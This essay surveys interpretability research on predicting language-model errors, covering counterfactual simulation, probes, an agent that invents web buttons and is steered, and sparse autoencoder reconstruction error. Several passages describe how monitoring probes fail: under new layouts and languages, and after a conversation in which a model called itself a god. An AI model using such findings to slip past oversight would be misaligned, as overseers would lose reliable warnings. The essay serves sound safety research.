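A mechanism that researchers find on ordinary inputs is more useful if it also helps to predict errors on unusual ones. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether mechanisms can do this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights. One of its five tasks asks whether the price of an item lies between two given amounts. The model answered 96 per cent of these questions correctly, but only 91 per cent when a lira sign replaced the dollar sign. Huang and colleagues wanted to identify the wrong answers without looking up the correct ones. Their best method has three steps.

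1. They write down a simple description of how to solve the task. Here it is to check whether the price is above the lower amount, check whether it is below the upper one, and say yes if both are true.
2. They search the activations for the part that holds one of these intermediate results. To confirm the location, they copy that part from one question's computation into another's. If the location is right, the second question's answer changes as the description implies.
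3. They take a new question and copy its intermediate result into the computations for several familiar questions. If these computations then give the answer that the copied result calls for, the model has probably solved the new question in its usual way. If they don't, the method predicts an error.

The score for a new question is the share of the k familiar computations that agree:

score = (number that give the expected answer) / k

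Huang and colleagues judged each method by its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. The table compares their method, counterfactual simulation, with the model's confidence and with a probe. Confidence is the probability the model gave to its own answer, and the table shows the best of several versions. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the question.

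| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence (AUC) | Probe (AUC) | Counterfactual simulation (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, with a new currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Who receives an object, with names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, with different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, with distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

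Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten settings with changed inputs, and its average AUC was 13.84 per cent above that of earlier methods. Testing on familiar inputs alone would have been misleading. On ordinary price questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.955 and counterfactual simulation had 0.907. When the currency sign changed, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation to 0.856. The probe had learned cues to correctness that the model did not use to reach its answer, and these cues stopped working when the wording changed.

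The advantage was smallest on the exam questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law. Huang and colleagues could describe only the questions' shared multiple-choice format, not how the model solves each kind of problem. The method therefore depends on someone already having a description of the task, although they argue that a partial one still helps. Their tests also used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, whereas only 9 per cent of the answers to the price questions were wrong, even after the change. The method can flag a wrong answer only after the model has given it, so it can't list in advance the questions that the model will get wrong.

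### Errors in the shape of a computation

Other researchers look for signs of error in the whole attribution graph, without first working out how the model solves the task. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replaced the neuron blocks of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and drew an attribution graph for each step the model wrote while solving problems. They then trained a classifier to separate right steps from wrong ones using numerical properties of each graph, such as how many features were active, how strongly they were active, and how densely they were connected.

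The classifier had an AUC of 0.925 on multi-step arithmetic, where the best of the simpler methods reached 0.765. On logic expressions the figures were 0.759 and 0.588, and on school word problems 0.702 and 0.626. But wrong steps are rare, so even a classifier with a good AUC is hard to use. Only 0.2 per cent of the logic steps were wrong, and to catch 95 per cent of the wrong ones, the classifier would also have to flag about 79 per cent of the correct ones. On arithmetic it would have to flag 37 per cent of the correct steps.

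The signs of error also differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.570 on the word problems, below the best simpler method, and one trained on word problems did worse than guessing on logic. A single classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and word problems, but on logic it scored only 0.652, compared with 0.759 for the specialised one. Developers who use this method therefore need examples of errors from every kind of task they care about. On arithmetic, the connections in the graph mattered less than the strength and influence of features. Leaving out the numbers that describe the connections lowered the score from 0.925 to 0.909, while leaving out those for the strength and influence of features lowered it to 0.883.

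Zhao and colleagues came closest to identifying a cause in one worked example. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and they used the graph to trace it to a feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and got the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. Both repairs fixed errors they had already found. They also say that the method takes too much computation to serve as an everyday check.

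*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied similar graphs to systems that look up documents before they answer, which can answer wrongly even when they have the right document. It compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct on each of three sets of questions that require combining several passages. In the graphs of right answers, influence passed through longer chains of steps and came from many parts of the text, whereas a few tokens dominated the graphs of wrong answers.

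A detector trained on half of these graphs judged the other half 11.53 per cent more accurately, on average, than the model did when asked whether its own answer was correct. The model's self-assessment is a weak baseline, and Guo and colleagues did not compare the detector with a probe. As in Zhao's study, the detector works on an answer that the model has already written.

Guo and colleagues also looked at 667 questions that came with both useful and distracting passages. When the model answered wrongly, its early layers had done less to connect the words of the question and had attended sooner to retrieved text that resembled the question. In the early layers, the researchers increased attention within the question by half and halved attention to the retrieved text. In later layers, they strengthened the question's influence on the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent. This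 supports their explanation, but the test appears to use the same 667 questions in which they found the pattern, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

For any of these explanations, another might fit equally well. Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) with networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as whether two inputs differ. Several different circuits within the same network reproduced its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, more than one algorithm matched, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

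This matters for predicting failures because explanations that agree on familiar inputs can disagree on new ones. Take two formulas for whether a and b differ, where each is 0 or 1:

a + b − 2ab  and  (a − b)²

Both formulas give 0 when the inputs are equal and 1 when they differ. If a and b are both 0.5, the first formula gives 0.5 and the second gives 0. A researcher who had tested only zeros and ones could not tell which formula the network uses, so they could not predict its output when both inputs are 0.5. Corrosion engineers had the same difficulty when Galvele's theory and Macdonald's both predicted how pitting voltage depends on chloride.

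Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reply that a network does have one true internal explanation. They distinguish explanations that only reproduce the network's outputs from those that also match its intermediate values at every layer. Requiring this match would rule out many rival explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also checked candidate algorithms against the networks' internal states, and more than one still passed. So even if a single true explanation exists, researchers may not have a test that identifies it.

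Another reply is that an explanation does not have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest that an explanation may only need to predict behaviour and let people control it. Huang and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that locations in the network where copying a value changed the answer as expected were generally also better at predicting errors. They suggest preferring the better predictor when two locations pass this copying test about equally well. Some locations in early layers passed the test but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes those values easily whether or not its final answer is right.

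On this view, researchers would compare rival circuits over a wider range of data, as Paris did with rival formulas for crack growth. They would find inputs for which the candidate circuits predict different outputs, then run the network on those inputs. Méloux and colleagues could list every candidate only because their networks were tiny. In a large language model, even if one circuit predicts the model's behavior better than all known rivals, there may be undiscovered circuits that would predict different failures.

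## Internal warning signals that come without an explanation

A developer may be able to keep a wrong answer from reaching a user without knowing which circuit produced it. Maintenance engineers often detect faults without knowing their cause, a practice called *condition monitoring*. They attach a vibration sensor to a pump, measure how strongly the pump vibrates when it is healthy, and set an alarm at a higher level. If the healthy level is 2 millimetres a second, the alarm might go off at 5. A worn bearing, a bent shaft or a loose bolt can each trigger the alarm, which doesn't distinguish between them.

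Knowing the mechanism makes the same sensor more informative. If the outer ring of a ball bearing has a pit, every ball that rolls over it gives the pump a small knock. In a simple bearing the knocks come at a frequency of

f = (n/2) · s · (1 − d/D)

where n is the number of balls, s the shaft's turns per second, d the diameter of a ball and D the diameter of the circle on which the balls travel. With nine balls, 30 turns a second and a d/D of 0.2, that is 108 knocks a second. An engineer who finds a peak at 108 in the vibration record knows which part is damaged. If the pump later runs at 40 turns a second, the formula puts the peak at 144. The alarm level has no formula behind it, so a healthy pump may set it off at a higher speed.

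Most warning signals from inside neural networks come without an explanation. They usually come from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's activations. According to Barez and colleagues, probe research flourished between 2016 and 2019, when people mostly used probes to test whether activations contain information such as a sentence's length or grammar. Researchers now also train probes to predict errors.

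### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, a researcher needs inputs for which the right answers are already known. The researcher runs the network on each input, records the activations at one layer and one token, and labels the record 1 if the network's answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. A standard fitting procedure, logistic regression, then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the result as

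p = σ(wᵀu), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here u is the list of activations, w has one weight for each of them, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. The activations come from the unchanged network, either at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, or from the finished answer.

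A probe often has more weights than training examples, so it can separate those examples perfectly by luck. Only its performance on inputs left out of training counts. Researchers usually measure this with the AUC, as Huang and colleagues did. Here, the AUC is the fraction of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the probe gives the wrong answer the higher score. If three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

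The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a particular alarm threshold will cause, or whether 70 per cent of answers scored 0.7 are wrong. A probe whose scores match the actual error rates in this way is *calibrated*.

### Errors of fact and reasoning

Some detectors use only the model's outputs. One of them, *semantic entropy*, asks the model the same question many times and groups the answers by meaning. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the score is

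H = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ

If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital five times out of ten and Sydney the other five, the entropy H of its answers is 0.69, a warning. But H misses errors that the model repeats consistently. If it names Sydney all ten times, H is 0, the same as for a model that is always right. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same weakness in SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers for contradictions.

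Probes need only one run of the model and might detect some of these confident errors. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell with showing in 2023 that classifiers on activations judged whether statements were true better than the probability the model gave to the text. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the best probe beat the best detector based on repeated answers on all 12 combinations of model and data set, by at least 0.367 in AUC and typically by 0.453. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, the repeated-answer detectors scored at most 0.633 and typically about 0.55 or less. That is close to guessing, so the gap partly reflects how badly they did in this setting. More complicated probes were no better than linear ones, with a difference of at most 0.01.

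*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a probe that tracks a model's activations through every step of a solution and estimates whether the final answer is right. The probe was calibrated on held-out problems.

Detecting a mistake is easier than predicting its consequences. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers inserted errors into the text that five models were reasoning from. A linear probe detected the errors with an AUC above 0.98, but its score did not predict whether an error would reach the final answer. Wrong answers were also about equally common at every level of confidence the models stated. Replacing the steps the probe flagged spoiled correct solutions nearly as often as it corrected wrong ones. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes the error signal in step-by-step reasoning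 as diagnostic, not causal.

### A web agent that invents buttons

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, looked for both a warning signal and an explanation for the same failure. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, as a web agent, which carries out tasks on websites one action at a time. At each step the model received the task, a simplified version of the page, its last few steps and a list of available actions, from which it had to choose. Asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although clicking the "Shop" link would have been valid. In 300 episodes of up to ten steps, the model took 2,071 actions, of which 32.6 per cent named page elements that were not available.

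Aghzal and colleagues trained probes at each of the model's 28 layers. They kept all the steps of an episode in the same data split, so a probe could not do well by recognising a task from its training examples. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe at layer 18 predicted invented actions with a test AUC of 0.80. Probes did better once the model had begun to write.

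A detector with an AUC of 0.80 still makes many mistakes. If the scores of invented and valid actions follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm that catches 80 per cent of the invented actions also goes off for about 36 per cent of the valid ones. In 100 actions, 33 of them invented, it would catch 26 of the invented actions and interrupt 24 valid ones.

Aghzal and colleagues then steered the model by converting a probe's weights into a direction that points from invented towards valid actions, and adding a multiple of it to the activations. This worked best at layer 17, as the model starts to name the page element. The table shows the results for the original list of actions and for a second layout. "Fixed" is the share of invented actions that became valid, and "broken" is the share of valid actions that became invented.

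| Steering strength | Original list: fixed | Original list: broken | Numbered list: fixed | Numbered list: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

At a strength of 80, steering on the original list fixed nothing and broke 96.9 per cent of the valid actions. At the end of the prompt, where the earliest warning came from, steering fixed at most 41.5 per cent and broke 10.8 per cent.

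If the rates for a strength of 40 held for all the agent's actions, steering would cut invented actions from 32.6 to about 9.5 per cent, and half of the remaining ones would be new errors caused by the steering. The rates match 35 of 41 invented actions fixed and 9 of 129 valid ones turned into errors, so a larger test could give rather different figures. An action also counts as fixed if it is on the list, whether or not it helps with the task.

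Aghzal and colleagues had much less success in finding an explanation. Earlier research had traced some invented answers to neuron blocks whose output overwhelms that of the attention heads, so the team tried over 40 combinations of strengthening heads and changing the strength of neuron blocks. The best combination tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved that of the neuron blocks in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9 per cent of the invented actions but broke 2.4 per cent of the valid ones, which would lower the overall error rate only from 32.6 to about 31.3 per cent. Amplifying a single neuron block tenfold caused errors, but these were garbled strings, whereas the model's natural errors were plausible labels such as "Search make, model, or keyword".

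They found part of the cause. When they translated the later layers' activations into words, the invented actions were mostly general ones such as "Search" or "Find", often reached by way of the Chinese word for "search". The model seems to pick a plan that makes sense for websites in general and then name the button the plan requires. But they could not tell what in a particular list of actions causes this. When they scrambled the list with random noise, the model often still chose correctly, because in half of the valid steps it had used the same element before and could copy it from its history.

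Aghzal and colleagues also tried to make matched pairs of runs by deleting the action the model had chosen. Doing so led the model to invent an action in only 38 per cent of cases. By the next step, the two runs made the same choice only 28 per cent of the time, so there was little to compare.

Aghzal and colleagues tested how far the signal depends on the layout by replacing a list in JSON, a common data format, with a numbered one (see the table). They kept the 300 tasks and the names of the page elements the same. The same steering direction then fixed 58.1 per cent of the invented actions instead of 85.4 per cent, and the probes became much less accurate. The direction had partly captured the format of the list. Nobody could have calculated the size of the loss from the probe's weights, so the researchers had to run the agent again to measure it.

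### Other changes that mislead a probe

Probes lose accuracy in many other settings. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared plain probes with probes on sparse-autoencoder features across 113 classification tasks. On eight tasks with altered test inputs, the sparse-autoencoder probes often did worse than plain ones, although the researchers had hoped that features with recognisable meanings would hold up better under difficult conditions. In one task, a single feature detected whether a text contained the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

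A high score can also come from an accident in the data. One feature distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to punctuation. In that data set, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a plain probe also relied on punctuation. Removing the final spaces could therefore weaken the detector, even if the wording stayed the same.

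Truthfulness probes can even reverse when applied to a new kind of data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on the open model Llama-3.3-70B had AUCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. But a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it usually rated the false ones as more truthful. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them. The directions that probes find also depend on the model's training. Representations of flattering lies were closer to those of other falsehoods in models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so a probe may need refitting after further training.

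A probe can fail just because concepts occur together in new combinations. Suppose that every training example contains either concepts A and B or concepts B and C, and the probe has to detect A. A probe that subtracts the strength of C from that of A separates the two groups perfectly, giving +1 for the first and −1 for the second. If a new input contains A and C, the probe gives 0, which doesn't indicate whether A is present.

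Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that superposition makes this worse. They estimate that if a model can represent a million concepts, with 100 active at a time, a linear probe needs about 20,000 activations to recover them, while a more elaborate method needs about 920. A typical model has around 4,000. In tests on artificial data with up to 500 concepts, linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.83 on new combinations. A slower method that works out the active concepts afresh for each input reached 0.92, or 0.97 when given the true concept directions. Sparse autoencoders did no better than plain probes, mainly because they had learned the wrong directions. Nobody has yet built such a test from natural text, so it is unclear how much of the failure on real inputs comes from new combinations.

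Even a single conversation can change what a probe's score means. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion weights, to tell factual answers to yes/no questions from false ones. They measured how well it separated the two with the margin

M = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

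summed over the questions q. Here φ is the probe's score for factuality, a⁺ the true answer and a⁻ the false one. If M is negative, the probe rates the false answers as more factual.

Lampinen and colleagues then gave the model prewritten conversations, as though it had taken part in them. In one, the AI made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. The margin for questions about chakras became negative, while the margin for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. The model answered 77.8 per cent of the chakra questions correctly without the conversation and none correctly after it. The probe therefore failed on the subject where the model had begun to give false answers. A developer who checked the probe during the conversation with ordinary science questions would have found nothing wrong.

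The effect was weaker in a model with 12 billion weights and almost absent in one with 4 billion. It was also much smaller when the model had merely written a science fiction story. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, some deliberately extreme, but also found that steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

### Warnings without forecasts

The Paris law and a probe both have fitted constants, but the probe is harder to use under new conditions. The Paris law includes the load, so an engineer can recalculate a part's life for a higher stress. A probe's formula contains only activations and weights, with no term for the layout of a list, the language or the length of a conversation. To find out how well the probe works after one of these changes, someone has to collect new inputs, establish which answers were wrong, and measure again.

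Training the probe on more kinds of input worked for the truthfulness probes and is worth doing, but it helps mainly with changes that someone has thought to include. Engineers who learn failure patterns purely from sensor records have the same difficulty. They would need records of machines that ran until they broke under every condition the machines might meet, and such records are expensive and often impossible to collect.

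The Paris law needs new tests too, for example when the alloy changes or the air is damp. But because of similitude, engineers usually don't need a new test for a different crack length or part shape. Developers have no such rule for deciding whether a numbered list is close enough to a JSON list to skip a new test.

On familiar inputs, a probe can still be useful. If its scores are calibrated, a developer can use them to decide which of an agent's actions to block, which to send to a person and which to let through, taking into account the harm each false alarm would do. The web agent's probe can be used this way because it gives its score before the agent acts, even though nobody knows why the agent invents buttons.

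When a bearing starts to knock, an engineer with a growth law can estimate how many weeks the pump can keep running, but a developer who has only a probe can't predict how often the agent will fail on a new kind of website.

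## What interpretability methods leave unexplained

Probes give warnings without explanations, while sparse autoencoders and transcoders, the tools behind many findings about features and circuits in language models, explain only part of what the network computes. Researchers can measure how much these tools leave out, and it is enough to matter for predicting failures.

### Splitting an activation into features and an error

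At each layer and each token, a language model's activation is a list of numbers, usually a few thousand of them. Call the list x. A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of features, each of which is a direction dᵢ of length 1, and there are many more directions than numbers in x. It rewrites x in steps that O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) set out in *Resurrecting the Salmon*:

1. An encoder multiplies x by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result. This gives every feature in the dictionary a raw score.
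2. A rule sets most of the scores to zero. The TopK rule keeps the k highest, while the JumpReLU rule keeps every score that exceeds the feature's own threshold. The scores that survive are the feature strengths fᵢ.
3. A decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Most versions also add a constant, which the formula below leaves out.
4. Whatever part of x this sum misses is the error, ε.

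The result is

x = Σ fᵢdᵢ + ε

This equation holds exactly, even for a useless dictionary, because ε is defined as the difference between x and the sum of the features. Suppose x is (3.3, 3.9, 2.1) and two features survive step 2, one with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 5, the other with direction (0, 0, 1) and strength 2. Their sum is (3, 4, 2), so ε is (0.3, −0.1, 0.1).

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make ε small on average while keeping few features active. Allowing more active features would shrink ε further, but a list of thousands of active features is no easier to read than the activation itself.

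A transcoder works the same way, except that it reads the input to a block of neurons and is trained to reproduce the block's output. Its ε is therefore the part of the block's computation that the features miss. A *cross-layer transcoder* covers every block in the network at once, and a feature it reads at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

### Scores for the unexplained part

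The usual score is the *fraction of variance unexplained*, or FVU. If x̂ is the reconstruction, x̄ the average activation, and E an average over many tokens, then

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a tool that always produces the average activation. Many papers report the "variance explained" instead, which is 1 − FVU.

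In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion weights and 36 layers. Their best design had 32,768 features per layer and used 360 of them on each token, across all layers together. Its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 27.07 per cent, lower than that of the three other designs they tested. FVU varied widely between layers. When they gave each layer ten features per token, it was 5 to 12 per cent in the first few layers, over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19, and under 4 per cent in the last. The best design shifted features towards the middle layers, but this lowered FVU there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

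FVU depends only on the size of the errors, not on whether they affect the model's answer. Two other scores apply to attribution graphs, which trace influence from the words of a prompt to the model's next token. Because the transcoder's reconstruction is inexact, the graph includes an *error node* at every layer and token position to represent the missing output. Researchers can inspect a feature node to see what it responds to, but they cannot do this with an error node.

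- The *completeness score* takes each node in turn and asks what share of its incoming influence comes from nodes other than error nodes. It then averages these shares, with more weight for nodes that matter more to the output.
- The *replacement score* follows influence all the way back from the output. It is the share that starts from the words of the prompt and not from an error node.

Zhuo and colleagues report a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617, averaged over 100 prompts. The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding an error node, a five-step path would avoid them only 0.9⁵ = 59 per cent of the time. On average, nearly two-fifths of the influence on the model's prediction started in error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Smaller models have scored higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes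 software for training such transcoders, gives replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and a one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2.

For predicting failures, the choice of prompts matters as much as the scores. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts for which the model predicted the next token correctly. This is reasonable for comparing designs, but it means the scores don't measure how much of a wrong prediction the features explain.

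The error nodes also limit what a graph can predict. With them included, the graph's version of the network gives exactly the same output as the original. But Hanna and Ameisen point out that this holds only for the input the graph was built on, because each error term is specific to that input. To get the error terms for a new input, a researcher has to run the original network on it, which already produces the output the graph was supposed to predict.

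### What is in the error

Random noise would be fairly harmless, because it would not favour any particular mistake. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the error is far from random. They ran about 247,000 activations from three open models through published autoencoders and fitted a matrix B that predicts the error directly from the activation:

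ε ≈ Bx

This accounted for 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. The size of the error was even more predictable, with a linear formula explaining 70 to 95 per cent of its variance in most layers.

The part of a sparse autoencoder's error that can be predicted by a linear function of the model's activations probably includes features that the dictionary is too small to hold, so larger dictionaries should reduce it. The rest, the *nonlinear error*, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on the nonlinear error alone, and these were less accurate and had less interpretable features than autoencoders trained on the linear part. When the researchers put reconstructions back into the model, the nonlinear error still raised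 the loss in proportion to its size.

Larger dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so doubling a dictionary's size probably won't much change which inputs it explains worst.

It is unclear whether the error would vanish with enough features. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted autoencoder errors with a power law plus a constant, so in their fit some error remains however large the autoencoder. Zhuo and colleagues fitted FVU to a plain power law, in which doubling the features lowers it by about 11 per cent. At that rate, halving the FVU would take about 76 times as many features. Their largest dictionary was only four times the size of their smallest. That range gives little help in telling whether the error levels off, just as single specimens gave little help in choosing between formulas for crack growth.

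Training an autoencoder on a single subject can explain more of a model's activations without making the autoencoder larger. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using only medical text, about 195,000 exam questions and similar items. These explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance than general autoencoders of comparable size. The remaining error was smaller, but a larger share of it was nonlinear. A hospital might well prefer an autoencoder trained this way, but it would have to know beforehand that the failures it is worried about concern medicine.

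O'Neill and colleagues also give two examples of what general dictionaries miss. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Anthropic researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in a dictionary of 34 million features. In another study, autoencoders trained on the kind of text used to pretrain models had no features for refusing a request, while those trained on chat data did. The second gap is more worrying for safety, because a developer studying why a chatbot stopped refusing would find no refusal features in an autoencoder trained only on pretraining text.

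### One direction that inflates the scores

An FVU can also look much better than it should. In many language models, a few activation values are enormous on certain tokens, often the first token of a text. These *massive activations* can be mostly independent of what the text says. Delisle and Tan found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that these activations make a single direction account for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied. They call the variance outside this direction the *content*.

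If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, the total score splits into two parts:

FVU = w · FVU(dominant) + (1 − w) · FVU(content)

An autoencoder reproduces the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the total error is roughly the content error multiplied by 1 − w. For Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w is about 1/890. The autoencoder left 33.0 per cent of the content unexplained, but this contributed only 33.0/890, or 0.037 per cent, to the total error, so the autoencoder appeared to explain 99.96 per cent of the variance. The content error in the standard autoencoders ranged from 12 to 33 per cent.

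This distortion is much larger in some published dictionaries than in others. Delisle and Tan divided the content FVU by the total FVU for several public collections and found median ratios of 98.8 for Qwen Scope, about 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and between 1.02 and 1.05 for Llama Scope, the original Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. The makers of Qwen Scope had excluded extreme activations from training, and excluding them from scoring too lowered its ratio to about 1.03. Zhuo and colleagues also discard extreme activations, so the distortion is less likely to affect their 27 per cent figure.

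The dominant direction also distorts measurements of which features matter. Researchers often measure a feature's importance by removing it and seeing how much worse the model does. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features by this test had no counterpart in a second autoencoder that differed only in its random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. An autoencoder can build the dominant direction from many different sets of partly aligned features, whose other components cancel out. Removing one of these features upsets the cancellation and damages the model, so the feature looks important although it is an accident of training. Researchers who use this test to pick features for a circuit could end up with a circuit that others can't reproduce.

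Delisle and Tan propose subtracting the dominant direction, training the autoencoder on what is left, and adding the direction back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in a second run from between 4 and 39.5 per cent to between 73 and 99.5 per cent. Most of the content error remained. It fell by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, to about 22 per cent, and by less than 5 per cent of its value in the other models.

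### Decomposing the weights

Autoencoders and transcoders imitate a network with a different kind of machine, which may reach similar results by another route. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the network's own weights instead. They write each weight matrix W as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece u_c v_cᵀ detects one direction in the incoming activation and writes one direction out. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact. A second network estimates which pieces matter for each token, and removing the others should not change the output.

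Bushnaq and colleagues want the unneeded pieces to be removable in any combination, not just all together. Without this requirement, a decomposition could contain a separate piece for every training example, each giving the right output for that example and never used otherwise. It would match the network perfectly on the training data, but it would be a lookup table and would not reveal how the network works. Training therefore includes a search for the partial removals that damage the output most, and the pieces are adjusted until the damage is small.

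When applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, the method produced about 10,000 pieces in use, of which about 205 mattered for a given token. The table shows how well different versions of the decomposed model predict text. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to predict text equally well.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
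|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the most important pieces | 3.02 | 8% |

At a loss of 2.71, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 6.7 per cent. At 3.02, the probability is 4.9 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's insertion of an autoencoder with 16 million features into a single layer of GPT-4, which reduced the model's performance to the level expected from about 10 per cent of its training. The comparison is rough, because it assumes that both models used their training equally well.

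Deliberate damage changed the network's output far more than random damage did. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original network's, with 0 meaning no change. They searched for the worst way to weaken the supposedly unneeded pieces, and the change was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. By then the altered network gave almost no probability to words the original would have written. They don't think complete resistance to such a search is desirable, since it can exploit harmless interference between pieces, but they expect that better versions can resist much more than this one does.

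They then traced how the pieces influence one another to produce attribution graphs. Bushnaq and colleagues stress that such a graph is not a computation anyone can run. It records how strongly one node influenced another on a particular input, but not the function that connects them. Suppose a node multiplies its two inputs, which are 3 and 2 on some prompt, so it outputs 6. Near this point the output rises by 2 for each unit of the first input and by 3 for each unit of the second, and a graph can record these slopes. If the inputs are 5 and 6 on a new prompt, extrapolating from the slopes gives 6 + 2·2 + 3·4 = 22, but the true output is 30.

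Quirke and colleagues had a runnable explanation because they could write their networks' addition procedure as an ordinary program and try any sum on it. Bushnaq and colleagues plan to study how pieces combine inside neurons, which a runnable version of their explanation would require. They describe their first results as encouraging but far from conclusive.

### Networks trained to be sparse

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to understand from the start. In a *weight-sparse* network, training forces most of the weights to zero, so each component connects to only a few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares such networks with ordinary, dense ones of similar loss on a set of simple tasks. The smallest circuits that could do the tasks were about 16 times smaller in the sparse networks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers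 Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for the role of single weights over the whole range of training text. Researchers could describe the role of a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in dense networks.

A sparse network is attractive for failure prediction because it could itself be the product that people use. Its circuits would then be parts of the model in use, with no approximation in between, so there would be no error term ε like the one a transcoder leaves. Some of its weights may still lack an explanation, but a researcher can list them.

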